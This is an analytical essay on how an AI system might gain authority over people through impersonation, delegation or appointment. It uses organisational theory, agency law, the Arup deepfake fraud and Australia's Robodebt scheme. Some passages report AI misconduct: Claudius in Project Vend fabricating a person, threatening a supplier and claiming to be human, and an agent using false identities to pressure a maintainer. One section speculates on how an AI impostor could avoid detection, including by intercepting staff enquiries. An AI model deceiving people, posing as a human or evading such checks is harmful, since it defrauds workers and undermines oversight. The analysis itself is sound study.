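# How an AI system could come to hold institutional authority over people: impersonation, delegation and appointment

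## What institutional authority is, and three ways an AI could come by it

Institutional authority is the power to give instructions that people follow because of the giver's position in an organisation or state. For example, a shop manager tells a clerk that Thursday's shift will start at seven instead of nine. The manager gives no reason, and the clerk arrives at seven without asking for one. An AI system could in principle hold the manager's position. How it might come to do so, and whether the clerk would keep following its instructions, are questions for sociology and law at least as much as for computer science.

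Suppose the manager had explained that a delivery now comes early, and the clerk had thought it over and agreed to come in. That would be persuasion, because the manager would have changed what the clerk believes or wants, and the clerk would be acting on that change. Compliance is doing what one is told, whether or not one agrees, and a stranger with a loud voice or a good trick can sometimes get it once. Organisations need compliance that continues from one instruction to the next without anyone having to win it again, which may be called standing obedience. The clerk who takes the new shift today will also take next week's rota and the stocktake after it. An AI that argues brilliantly does not hold authority just because of that, since it has to make its case every time and the listener can always refuse.

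### Obedience to an office

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of why people obey a post in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He identified three grounds on which people accept commands as rightful: long custom, devotion to an exceptional individual, and belief in a body of rules and in the right of those who hold office under those rules to give orders. He called the last of these legal-rational authority. People under it obey the office-holder only because of the office, and only within the limits set by the rules. The manager can change the clerk's shift but cannot tell the clerk whom to marry. When the manager resigns, the clerk obeys the successor in the same way, even if the two have never met.

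An AI in office is conceivable because the office is separate from whoever fills it. If people obey the post, what occupies it may matter little. But Weber's official drew a salary, hoped for promotion and answered to a superior who could discipline him, and these pressures helped to keep him inside the rules, whereas a program has no salary to lose. The analyst firm RedMonk (2024) reproduced a maxim, reputedly from a 1970s IBM presentation, that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable.

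Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. To accept it, the person must understand it, believe it is consistent with the organisation's purpose and compatible with their own interests, and be able to carry it out. Workers do not check these conditions for every order. Barnard's explanation was that many orders fall within a "zone of indifference", where people comply without questioning the superior's right to give them. The zone is wider the more the benefits of the job outweigh its burdens.

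Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, adopted the idea and called it the "zone of acceptance". "Acceptance" is the better word because the subordinate need not be indifferent. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, wrote that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another's decision guide him "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". This covers the clerk who comes in at seven without wondering whether the hour is sensible, and also the clerk who thinks it a stupid hour and comes anyway. In Simon's own example, a fireman does not choose between a two-inch hose and an extinguisher; his officers choose and give him the order. According to Simon, organisations work this way so that each decision is made by whoever can make it most expertly. That is also the obvious argument for handing decisions to a capable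 AI, but it explains only why an organisation would want to do so, not why anyone would obey.

Simon added that real organisations divide authority by subject. A line officer who follows the accounting department's rules on requisitions is under that department's authority only for requisitions. An AI could likewise hold authority over shifts while a human manager keeps authority over everything else. Simon thought that when two commands conflict, the subordinate should at least have one determinate person to obey. So where a human and an AI both give instructions, it is worth finding out which of them the staff follow when the instructions conflict.

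The journal article *The Concept of Authority* objects to Barnard's theory that it is hard to say authority rests on the subordinate's consent when superiors in fact have the last word. The article responds by separating what people consider at the edge of Simon's zone from what they consider inside it. Near the edge, a worker thinks about pay, other jobs and the risk of being fired. Well inside it, the order alone decides what the worker does. Consent and coercion can therefore both be present in the same job. According to *Barnard's Regret*, Barnard came to believe, nearly two decades after his book, that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority does. That second article proposes that members accept the institution's needs on ethical grounds, whereas Barnard had earlier described them as merely indifferent.

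If that is even partly right, both people's pay and their opinion of whoever commands them matter. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that whoever commands them is entitled to do so. Justified authority is authority that people have good reason to obey, whatever they believe about it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the best-known test for justified authority. An AI could have either without the other, since a workforce might defer to a system that allocates work badly or ignore one that allocates it well.

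### What widens and narrows the zone

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, asked why a rational person would agree to be told what to do. He compared a sales contract, in which the parties settle in advance exactly what one will do for the other and at what price, with an employment contract, in which the worker takes a wage and lets the employer choose tasks later from an agreed range. The employment contract suits both parties when the worker has little preference among the tasks and the employer does not yet know which it will need. Tasks the worker strongly objects to are better left out of the range or paid for separately. For example, a clerk may agree to let the employer move a shift within the week but not transfer the clerk to another city.

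A worker can still disobey an order that falls within the agreed range. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) builds its model around this possibility. A manager and a worker share a project that lasts two periods. The manager can find out which of two actions is right and order it, but only the worker can carry it out. The right action earns the employer *H* in each period, and the worker gets a private benefit *b* from whichever action he prefers. A worker who disobeys reveals that his preferences conflict with the employer's, and the employer may then replace him for the second period, at a cost *s*<sub>P</sub> to itself and *s*<sub>A</sub> to him. Both sides discount the second period by a factor δ, between 0 and 1.

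Now take a worker who dislikes the order. If he disobeys he enjoys *b* at once and pays *s*<sub>A</sub> later, which is worth *b* − δ*s*<sub>A</sub>. If he obeys he gets nothing now, keeps his job, and does as he likes in the last period, which is worth δ*b*. So he obeys when

δ(*b* + *s*<sub>A</sub>) ≥ *b*.

This assumes that he believes the threat. The employer gains from replacing him only if β*H* > *s*<sub>P</sub>, where β is the chance that the new worker's preferences match the employer's. A worker has room to ignore orders if he can easily find another job (a small *s*<sub>A</sub>) or is expensive to replace (a large *s*<sub>P</sub>). Tenured professors are the usual example. Marino and colleagues also found, in a US survey of organisations from 1996–97 and 2002, that workers had more autonomy where they were costly to replace and where they had good outside options. That fits the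 model, though autonomy is an indirect measure of disobedience, and employers may give valued staff more freedom for other reasons.

These conditions can hold when the manager is an AI, as long as somebody would carry out the dismissal. If a company announces that an AI is in charge of the shop floor but would never discipline anyone for ignoring it, the threat is empty and the zone shrinks to what people will do from habit or goodwill. If workers dislike taking orders from a machine, defiance would bring its own satisfaction. This would enter the model as a larger *b*, though the model can't predict how much larger, and the employer would need a stronger threat to get the same obedience.

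### Actual and apparent authority

Lawyers ask instead when one person's words or acts legally bind another. The usual American statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow although no legislature enacted it. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

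An agent has actual authority to do something when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. A person has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the person may act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates the importance of the last condition with a Massachusetts case from 2006. Albert Arillotta bought scrap railcars by e-mail and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36, which bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, a company that shared an office with Arillotta and had given him an e-mail address at its domain. The court found the company not liable. An e-mail address shows some connection with a company, but if it were enough to confer authority, the night watchman could bind the company to the same contracts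 as the president. DeMott observes that a title is different because it indicates what kinds of things its holder may do. In her example, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company sent out an agent to engage singers and privately restricted the terms he could offer. He offered the normal terms of the trade, and the company had to honour them because the singers had no reason to suspect a restriction.

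An impostor using a cloned voice to pose as the finance director is in Arillotta's position or a worse one, because the claim is the impostor's own and the company has done nothing to support it. Under a related rule, however, the company can be liable for others' losses if it knows they are being misled in this way and takes no reasonable steps to tell them.

Under American law, an AI does not become an agent with apparent authority just because a company gives it the title of manager. The Restatement allows "any person" to serve as an agent, but its commentary treats a computer program as an instrumentality of whoever uses it, incapable of being an agent or a principal. DeMott, who was the Restatement's chief drafter, explains that a program cannot itself hold legal rights or bear obligations, and she classes it with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. An employer can sometimes escape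 liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott rejects the comparison for a program that malfunctions, even in a way that nobody foresaw, so in her view the program's user cannot escape liability on that ground.

The comparison to a fax machine fits AI less well than it used to. Desai (2026) describes AI agents as software that perceives the world, reasons, and acts autonomously on a user's instructions, and RedMonk wondered whether apparent agency might apply to such systems. The answer may matter little to an outsider who wants to hold a company to its AI's word, because the company is responsible for its instruments either way. It matters more to the clerk who receives the AI's instructions. An employee is the employer's agent, and the American Law Institute gives agents a duty to comply with lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated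 by the principal". On a plain reading, an employer cannot designate a program, because a program is not a person. If a program's instruction binds the clerk at all, it does so as the employer's own instruction, sent through a machine.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Canada, held the airline to what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within days. The airline refused because its policy, set out on another page of the same website, excluded claims made after travel. A representative conceded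 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused Moffatt a loss through his reasonable reliance on it. He added that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

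The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation rather than apparent authority, so the case is weak evidence that a chatbot can hold apparent authority. It is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today noted that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to a mailing list of legal scholars, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Still, the case suggests that a company may have to stand by what a machine says even when everybody knows it is a machine, since Air Canada was held liable although both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. But the chatbot gave Moffatt information, not orders, and Air Canada's staff were free to overrule it. They did, and the airline paid only because the tribunal made it, so an organisation can be liable for what an AI tells people even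 if nobody in the organisation has to obey the AI.

### Three routes to the position

An AI could come to give instructions that people follow by impersonation, by delegation or by appointment.

Impersonation is issuing instructions while posing as a human who holds authority, without that person's consent. The AI relies on that person's authority and has none of its own. An employee who obeys a forged call from the chief executive is obeying the office, as Weber would expect, but is mistaken about who is speaking.

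Delegated authority is power over a defined class of decisions that an organisation hands to a system while keeping the office and the responsibility. The system may decide who works on Thursday, or which benefit claims need investigation, but the letter still goes out in the organisation's name. The law requires the principal to perform some acts in person. Where the law allows delegation, the organisation may be responsible for decisions it cannot effectively check. Kolt (2026), who applies the economics and law of agency to AI, identifies three difficulties: the agent knows things the principal does not, it has discretion, and it may not be loyal. Ordinary remedies such as monitoring may fail against systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

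Appointed authority is power attached to a named position, such as manager, minister or director, that the AI is said to hold. Luna, the AI store manager of a shop in San Francisco, is an example. An announcement may give an AI a title that the law does not recognise, but the title could still affect behaviour. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out that people judge conduct by the role of whoever engages in it. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but an employee may not give them to the boss. They ask whether such norms carry over when an AI fills the role, without assuming the answer. Unlike most human managers, an AI also has a provider, and they observe that this third party shapes every such relationship.

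The boundaries are not sharp. Suppose a chief executive authorises an AI double that speaks to staff with her face and voice. Because she has consented, this is by definition not impersonation, and if the staff know they are talking to an AI, it is delegation. If they think they are talking to her, they are making the same mistake as the victims of a forgery, even though she consented. The double therefore lies between impersonation and delegation, closer to one or the other depending on what the staff have heard about it.

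An AI "manager" that only recommends falls between delegation and appointment. It has the title, but a human must review and formally take each decision, an arrangement known as human sign-off. If the reviewer often decides otherwise, the manager has less power than an untitled program that sets the rota unsupervised. If she approves everything unread, it has much more power than its formal role gives it. The title therefore doesn't show how much power the system has. To find out, one would have to count how often the reviewer departs from its recommendations and learn what happens to her when she does.

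### Four tests of durability

Getting an instruction followed once is much easier than holding a position. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Disclosure: does the authority survive people learning that it is an AI?
2. Challenge: does it survive a formal challenge, such as a grievance, an appeal or a lawsuit?
3. Refusal: does it survive somebody refusing to obey?
4. Succession: does it survive a change in the people who set it up?

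If people still follow a decision after learning that an AI made it, the AI's authority has survived disclosure, even if they are surprised or annoyed. A clerk may be taken aback to hear that software wrote the rota and still come in at seven. Whether the AI's authority survives a challenge depends on whose authority the court or tribunal upholds. If the decision can stand only once a human official adopts it, the AI's authority has not survived, or not on its own.

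When someone refuses, the conditions in the model of disobedience apply again. Somebody has to be able and willing to penalize the person who refuses. An AI might have the power to cut a worker's hours itself, or it might depend on a human manager to act on its complaint. If it depends on the manager, the staff will soon learn how often the manager does.

Succession is the hardest of the four to observe, because most AI systems in positions of authority have not been there long enough. Legal rules on agency offer a rough guide. According to the American Law Institute, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority by telling the agent so, whatever the two had agreed, with narrow exceptions such as certain irrevocable proxies. Apparent authority can last longer, because it ends only when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that it continues. Similarly, staff who have taken their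 shifts from an AI system for two years may keep doing so after the board has withdrawn its approval, because nobody has told them. That inertia should not count as passing. The authority survives a change of people if the newcomers know what they have inherited and leave it in place, or if they try to remove it and cannot.

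## Posing as a human superior: the Arup video call

In January 2024 a clerk in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) of the company's money because he believed its chief financial officer had told him to. The Hong Kong police announced the fraud in February without naming the company. Arup identified itself in May, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

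### The call and the transfers

The clerk worked in the finance department. Kong reported in *Everyone looked real* that the clerk received a message in mid-January, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He joined a video conference with four to six other people. According to Fortune (2024), he put aside his initial suspicions before he transferred any money.

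The Standard's *$200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*, which draws on a police briefing, gives the fullest account of that meeting. The clerk was the only real participant. The fraudsters had imitated staff of the head office's finance department, whom he recognised. They asked him to introduce himself briefly and gave him no other chance to speak. The supposed chief financial officer gave investment instructions, told him to transfer funds and abruptly ended the call.

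The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to the legislature in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters had recorded the conference beforehand, using publicly available clips of the officer's face and voice. The people shown on screen therefore could not have answered a question. After the call, the fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message, and the clerk made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts within a week.

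The fraud came to light when he contacted head office. The Standard reports that he did so a week after the transfers, whereas Fortune reports that the company began its enquiries a week after the first message. The police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), so the false officer held authority for about two weeks at most.

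The police attributed the scheme to human fraudsters, although they had arrested nobody when they announced it. Software supplied the faces and voices but, as far as anyone has reported, made no decisions. The case therefore shows how well impersonation can work, but not whether an AI would attempt it or could manage it alone. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) and said that "someone successfully pretended to be somebody else".

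### Why the clerk obeyed

Arup's staff already followed the chief financial officer's instructions, so the fraudsters did not need to build authority of their own. They only had to mislead the clerk about who was speaking. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone tried to persuade him that the payments were a good idea.

The clerk's early suspicion suggests that a secret transfer ordered by message lay near the edge of his zone of acceptance. Seeing familiar colleagues on the call seems to have moved it well inside. According to RTHK (2024), Baron Chan, the police officer who briefed reporters, said that the clerk made the transfers because the people on the call "looked like the real people". Once the call had convinced him of who was speaking, he kept making transfers on instructions sent by text message, and for a few days this looked very much like standing obedience.

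Posing as a superior also helped hide that the video was a recording and could not answer questions. Another officer, Tyler Chan, explained in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally do not interrupt them. The fraudsters claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given their instructions, so the victim never asks for clarification.

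### Why borrowed authority is brief

The instructions lost their authority as soon as the clerk contacted head office, which would have confirmed them if the real officer had given them. An impostor's authority therefore lasts only as long as nobody makes such a check, which any member of staff is free to do.

For the same reason, an impostor cannot exercise authority openly. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 in a Scam* (2025) describes a March 2025 case in which a supposed lawyer stressed the need for confidentiality and had the victim sign a non-disclosure agreement. The victim then joined a video call with a fabricated chief executive and transferred more than US$499,000 the next day. Real executives sometimes ask for secrecy too, but an impostor needs it for every order, so it can only give instructions that one frightened or trusting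 person can carry out quietly. It cannot announce a policy to the whole firm or have its decisions minuted at a board meeting that the real officer attends. If the Arup clerk had refused to pay, the false officer could not have disciplined him, because a complaint to the personnel department would have exposed the fraud.

Impersonation alone doesn't give an impostor legal authority either. Apparent authority can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent", according to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries. Courts have applied the same rule to impostors. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes a dispute in which a company called Logix argued that another, Siam, had given apparent authority to the fraudster who made a sale agreement in Siam's name. The court struck out the claim. A federal court in Texas refused to find that impostors had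 apparent authority to accept payment for a company called Okonite, because Okonite had done nothing to create that authority. Vinson & Elkins' *Who's to Blame* cautions that this was one judge's opinion, in a case where the victim had gathered little evidence.

Those disputes concern outsiders who dealt with an impostor. An employee is in an even stronger position, because he owes his duty to the company, and ignoring someone who only pretends to speak for the company would not breach that duty.

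### AI systems that claimed to be human

AI systems have also presented themselves as human without a criminal telling them to. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment called Project Vend with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office's messaging system.

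On 31 March Claudius reported discussing restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When an actual employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

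Anthropic's staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to the company's security team. It eventually noted that it was April Fool's Day, and wrote up a meeting with security that never took place. At this meeting it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. After giving the staff this explanation, it went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

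Claudius's claim was not impersonation in the sense used here, because Claudius made up a person instead of posing as a real one who held authority. The claim also gained it nothing. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop at Claudius's request throughout the experiment, and they knew it was an AI. Whatever power it had to direct people came from the arrangement between the two companies. While hiring, Luna, the store manager in San Francisco, did not say that it was an AI, which is less serious than making a false claim.

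In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false online identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve its code, and that the maintainer refused. The invented people had no authority over the maintainer, who could refuse them without consequences. The request would have been harder to refuse if the agent had posed as the maintainer's employer.

### The authorised double

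A manager may also choose to have an AI system impersonate her. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines the idea of AI clones that are trained on a manager's messages and past decisions, imitate her manner and act in her place. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Each participant spent 15 minutes writing a story about a workplace with such a clone, and the others responded as if they worked there. The researchers did not observe any clone at work, so the stories show only what participants expected.

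Participants thought workers would trust a clone at first because they already trusted the manager it imitated. Hu and colleagues call this "borrowed credibility". The Arup fraudsters exploited much the same thing, without the consent of the people they impersonated. One manager expected a clone to carry more weight than a human assistant, whom he described as "another person who might distort information".

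Because a clone has the manager's permission, it can give instructions openly. A worker who doubts an instruction can ask the manager, and the clone can carry on whether she confirms the instruction or corrects it. Its authority is therefore delegated, provided that she was entitled to hand over the decisions and the staff know they are dealing with a clone. One manager in the workshops imagined a list of decisions that her clone could approve by itself, with an alert to her when something needed her judgment. Another proposed visible ranks, so that staff could ignore a clone below "Gold level" but would carry out any command from one that had reached it.

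Staff would need to see a clone's limits to tell when it had gone beyond what the manager allowed. Managers in the workshops feared returning to find themselves blamed for things their clones had said, and workers feared being blamed for following a clone's advice. Some also worried that they could not tell whether a message came from the manager or the clone.

The workers therefore wanted explicit agreements about where a clone could appear. A junior programmer thought it would be "disrespectful" to send a clone to a one-to-one meeting, where she hoped to make a good impression. Another worker asked why he should respect a manager who could not be bothered to work with him at all. If that reaction is common, a manager who sends her clone everywhere will lose the respect that the clone's authority depends on.

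A manager and a worker both predicted that employers would replace staff who refused to deal with clones. Another worker thought refusal would succeed in industries where talent is scarce. This is what we would expect from the model of disobedience. The threat of replacement is more credible than any threat the false officer at Arup could have made, because a real employer backs the clone.

### If nobody checks

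Impersonation could last longer than the two weeks it did at Arup, where it arguably ended only because the clerk eventually asked. If he had not, the payments might have continued. An impostor that made smaller demands might last even longer. For example, an AI posing as a regional manager could move shifts by an hour for months without giving anyone a reason to call the real manager.

The impostor can't control when someone questions whether its orders came from the real manager. She gives orders of her own, which will sooner or later contradict the false ones. She visits the shop, or somebody mentions the new shifts to her at lunch. Each further instruction, and each further person who receives one, adds another chance of discovery. An impostor can stay hidden longer by asking for very little, but that also limits its authority.

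A more capable impostor might intercept the clerk's enquiry. Greig said that the criminals had compromised none of Arup's systems, so when the clerk contacted head office he reached real people. An AI that controlled the company's telephones and e-mail could answer in their place and, unlike a recording, hold a conversation. Greig made a live fake of his own face in about 45 minutes with open-source software, though he did not find it very convincing. Interception is the most serious version of the objection, but the AI would have to cover every route between the staff and the real manager, including conversations in person.

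If the real manager is ill or has died, nobody can ask her whether the orders are hers. But an organisation that knows she is gone will usually name someone to act for her, and that person will want to know who has been giving orders. An authorised clone could more easily keep its role after the manager it copies is gone. In a story by one of the managers in the workshops, his clone knows the staff's tasks so well that nobody looks up when he walks by. If staff kept obeying such a clone after he was gone, they would be relying on authority that he had delegated and the company had not withdrawn.

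The law can also hold a principal to a false appearance that it helped to create. In American law, according to a text on Open Casebook, a principal may have to honour a deal if it carelessly led an outsider to believe that someone could act for it. A court was more reluctant in a case reported by the British law firm Hill Dickinson. The firm's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* explains that merely putting someone in a position to commit fraud is not decisive, and that the common law has so far avoided making carelessness alone a ground for holding the principal to the deal. Even under the American rule, liability for a past deal does not oblige anyone to obey the impostor in future, and the company can end the impostor's power by telling its staff about the impersonation. If the company learns that an AI has been posing as its finance director and lets it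 continue, the AI will keep its power only because the company has now authorised it.

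## Decisions delegated to software: Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a computer program to claim back welfare payments that the government believed it had overpaid. The program divided a person's yearly income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. This was simple automation, not AI, but the scheme is an unusually large and well-documented example of delegated authority. A government department sent the program's conclusions to hundreds of thousands of people as its own. The courts and a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined what had gone wrong.

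A welfare recipient who contacted the department about a Robodebt letter would have learned that the letter was genuine, whereas the false finance chief at Arup lost his power as soon as the clerk contacted head office.

### How the program found debts

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the part of the Department of Human Services that paid the benefits. The more they earned in a fortnight, the less benefit they were due for that fortnight. The tax office had its own records of what employers had paid each person, but these covered longer periods, often a whole year.

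The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, describes how the program checked the income people reported while on benefits against their tax records. The program spread a person's income for the year evenly over the 26 fortnights, a method known as income averaging. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the program inferred that the person had under-reported and been overpaid.

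Suppose a casual shop worker earns A$26,000 in a year. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. The shop has no shifts for her in the other 13, so she claims unemployment benefit and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplification of the real rates). She is entitled to the full A$500 for each fortnight she claims, and she receives it.

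The program calculates her average income as 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income would be entitled to only

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

It therefore concludes that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and that she owes A$5,850. In fact she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage every fortnight, but for the shop worker it moves income from the fortnights when she worked to the fortnights when she didn't. These mistakes don't cancel out, because people mostly claim benefits in fortnights when they earn little, and averaging adds income to those fortnights. According to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the social policy professor Peter Whiteford pointed out that governments had amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take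 casual and part-time work. The program was therefore most likely to make mistakes about recipients who had taken the work that governments were encouraging.

### Who had to prove what

When the figures differed, the program automatically sent the recipient a letter. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judgment in a class action over the scheme, the recipient then had to confirm or correct the income information by a certain date. Otherwise the department would rely on the tax office's figures. Recipients who sent no evidence, or not enough to explain the difference, received a second letter demanding repayment.

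The burden of proof was on the shop worker, who usually needed payslips or bank statements to show that she had not earned A$1,000 in a particular fortnight. The scheme covered income as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to find payslips several years old, perhaps from an employer that no longer existed. If someone didn't reply, the program treated the average as confirmed, even though they might have moved house, fallen ill or not understood the letter.

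No official had to check the result before the department demanded the money, and The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the debt notices went out without human oversight. The second letter mentioned a right of review. If a recipient had not managed to answer the first letter, a reviewer might be the first person to consider the evidence, and only if the recipient asked for a review.

### How many paid, and why

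Australia's federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. According to the Federal Court of Australia, it recovered about A$751 million (about 43 per cent of the amount claimed) from about 381,000 of them (about 88 per cent).

The Commonwealth could deduct a debt from someone's future benefits, keep their tax refund or take money from their bank account, and it also used private debt collectors. The court's totals do not separate money that people handed over from money that the Commonwealth took, so they do not show that 88 per cent obeyed. Some of the other 52,000 people may have refused to pay, and the department may not have pursued others before the scheme ended.

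Many people also did what the first letter asked, even though it meant searching through old records and might leave them owing money. Of the class action's roughly 648,000 members, about 202,000 received nothing from its first settlement. The department had worked out most of these people's debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied.

The letters gave recipients little reason to believe that the debts were real. They contained a discrepancy, a deadline and, later, a sum to pay. Some recipients presumably believed the claim because Centrelink had made it, which is closer to trusting an office than to being persuaded. Others may have doubted the debt but paid because the department that demanded the money also controlled their income. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, noted that many recipients were poorly equipped to understand or challenge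 the claims, and that the Commonwealth had far greater resources and information.

An employer may hesitate to dismiss a worker who is expensive to replace, but the department had every reason to carry out its threats, because deducting a debt from someone's next benefit payment cost it very little and brought in money. Refusal was therefore unlikely to work for long unless the recipient could get the debt withdrawn.

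People who wrote to the court about the settlement described financial hardship, anxiety and shame at being treated as welfare cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after the Commonwealth demanded money he did not owe.

### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers had doubts about averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services consulted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. According to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required officials to consider what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation.

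By early March the warning had disappeared. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and contained an assurance that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as part of a package that the government expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct.

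Recipients began to challenge their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. By 30 May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The Commonwealth neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. A successful challenge cleared only that recipient's debt, and the program kept sending the same kind of letter to other people, most of whom probably never heard about the case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings with significant legal conclusions about social security.

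The scheme also continued after its problems became public. By the end of 2016 critics were publicly saying that averaging was inaccurate and suggesting that it was unlawful, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. However, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

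The scheme also continued under new ministers. Marise Payne was the minister for human services when her department proposed it, and Alan Tudge became minister in February 2016. The Royal Commission found that Tudge abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. That month a law firm announced that it was investigating a class action. On 27 November the Commonwealth conceded a test case, *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia*. It agreed to court declarations that one person's debt was invalid because no decision-maker could have been satisfied, on the information available, that the person owed it. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

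The government withdrew the scheme about five years after the first legal warning. The scheme had run for more than four of those years, including almost three after the beginning of 2017, when, in the Royal Commission's view, its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. Objections from recipients and the tribunal had not been enough to stop it. It lasted only about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice, but it is hard to know how much of that speed was due to the advice and how much to the lawsuits.

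The demands had no proper legal basis at any point in this period. People kept complying because of what they believed about the department and what it could do to them. Neither changed when a lawyer wrote a critical memo or a tribunal upheld someone else's appeal.

### A letter that was not a decision

*Amato* concerned whether the evidence was good enough to support a debt. In an earlier case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter contains a decision at all. The taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest.

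An official discussed the debt with Pintarich and then typed some details into a template. The computer system produced a letter, dated 8 December 2014, in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 if he paid by the end of January. According to the letter, that sum included the interest. The official sent the letter without reading it. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office waived only a small part of the interest, and he went to court to make it honour the letter. The official testified that when he sent the letter, he had not decided whether to waive the interest and had wrongly thought he lacked the authority to do so.

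He lost by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with him about the natural meaning of the letter. But in their view, a decision to waive interest required both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so the office had made no decision and was free to decide differently later. The judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch would rarely occur.

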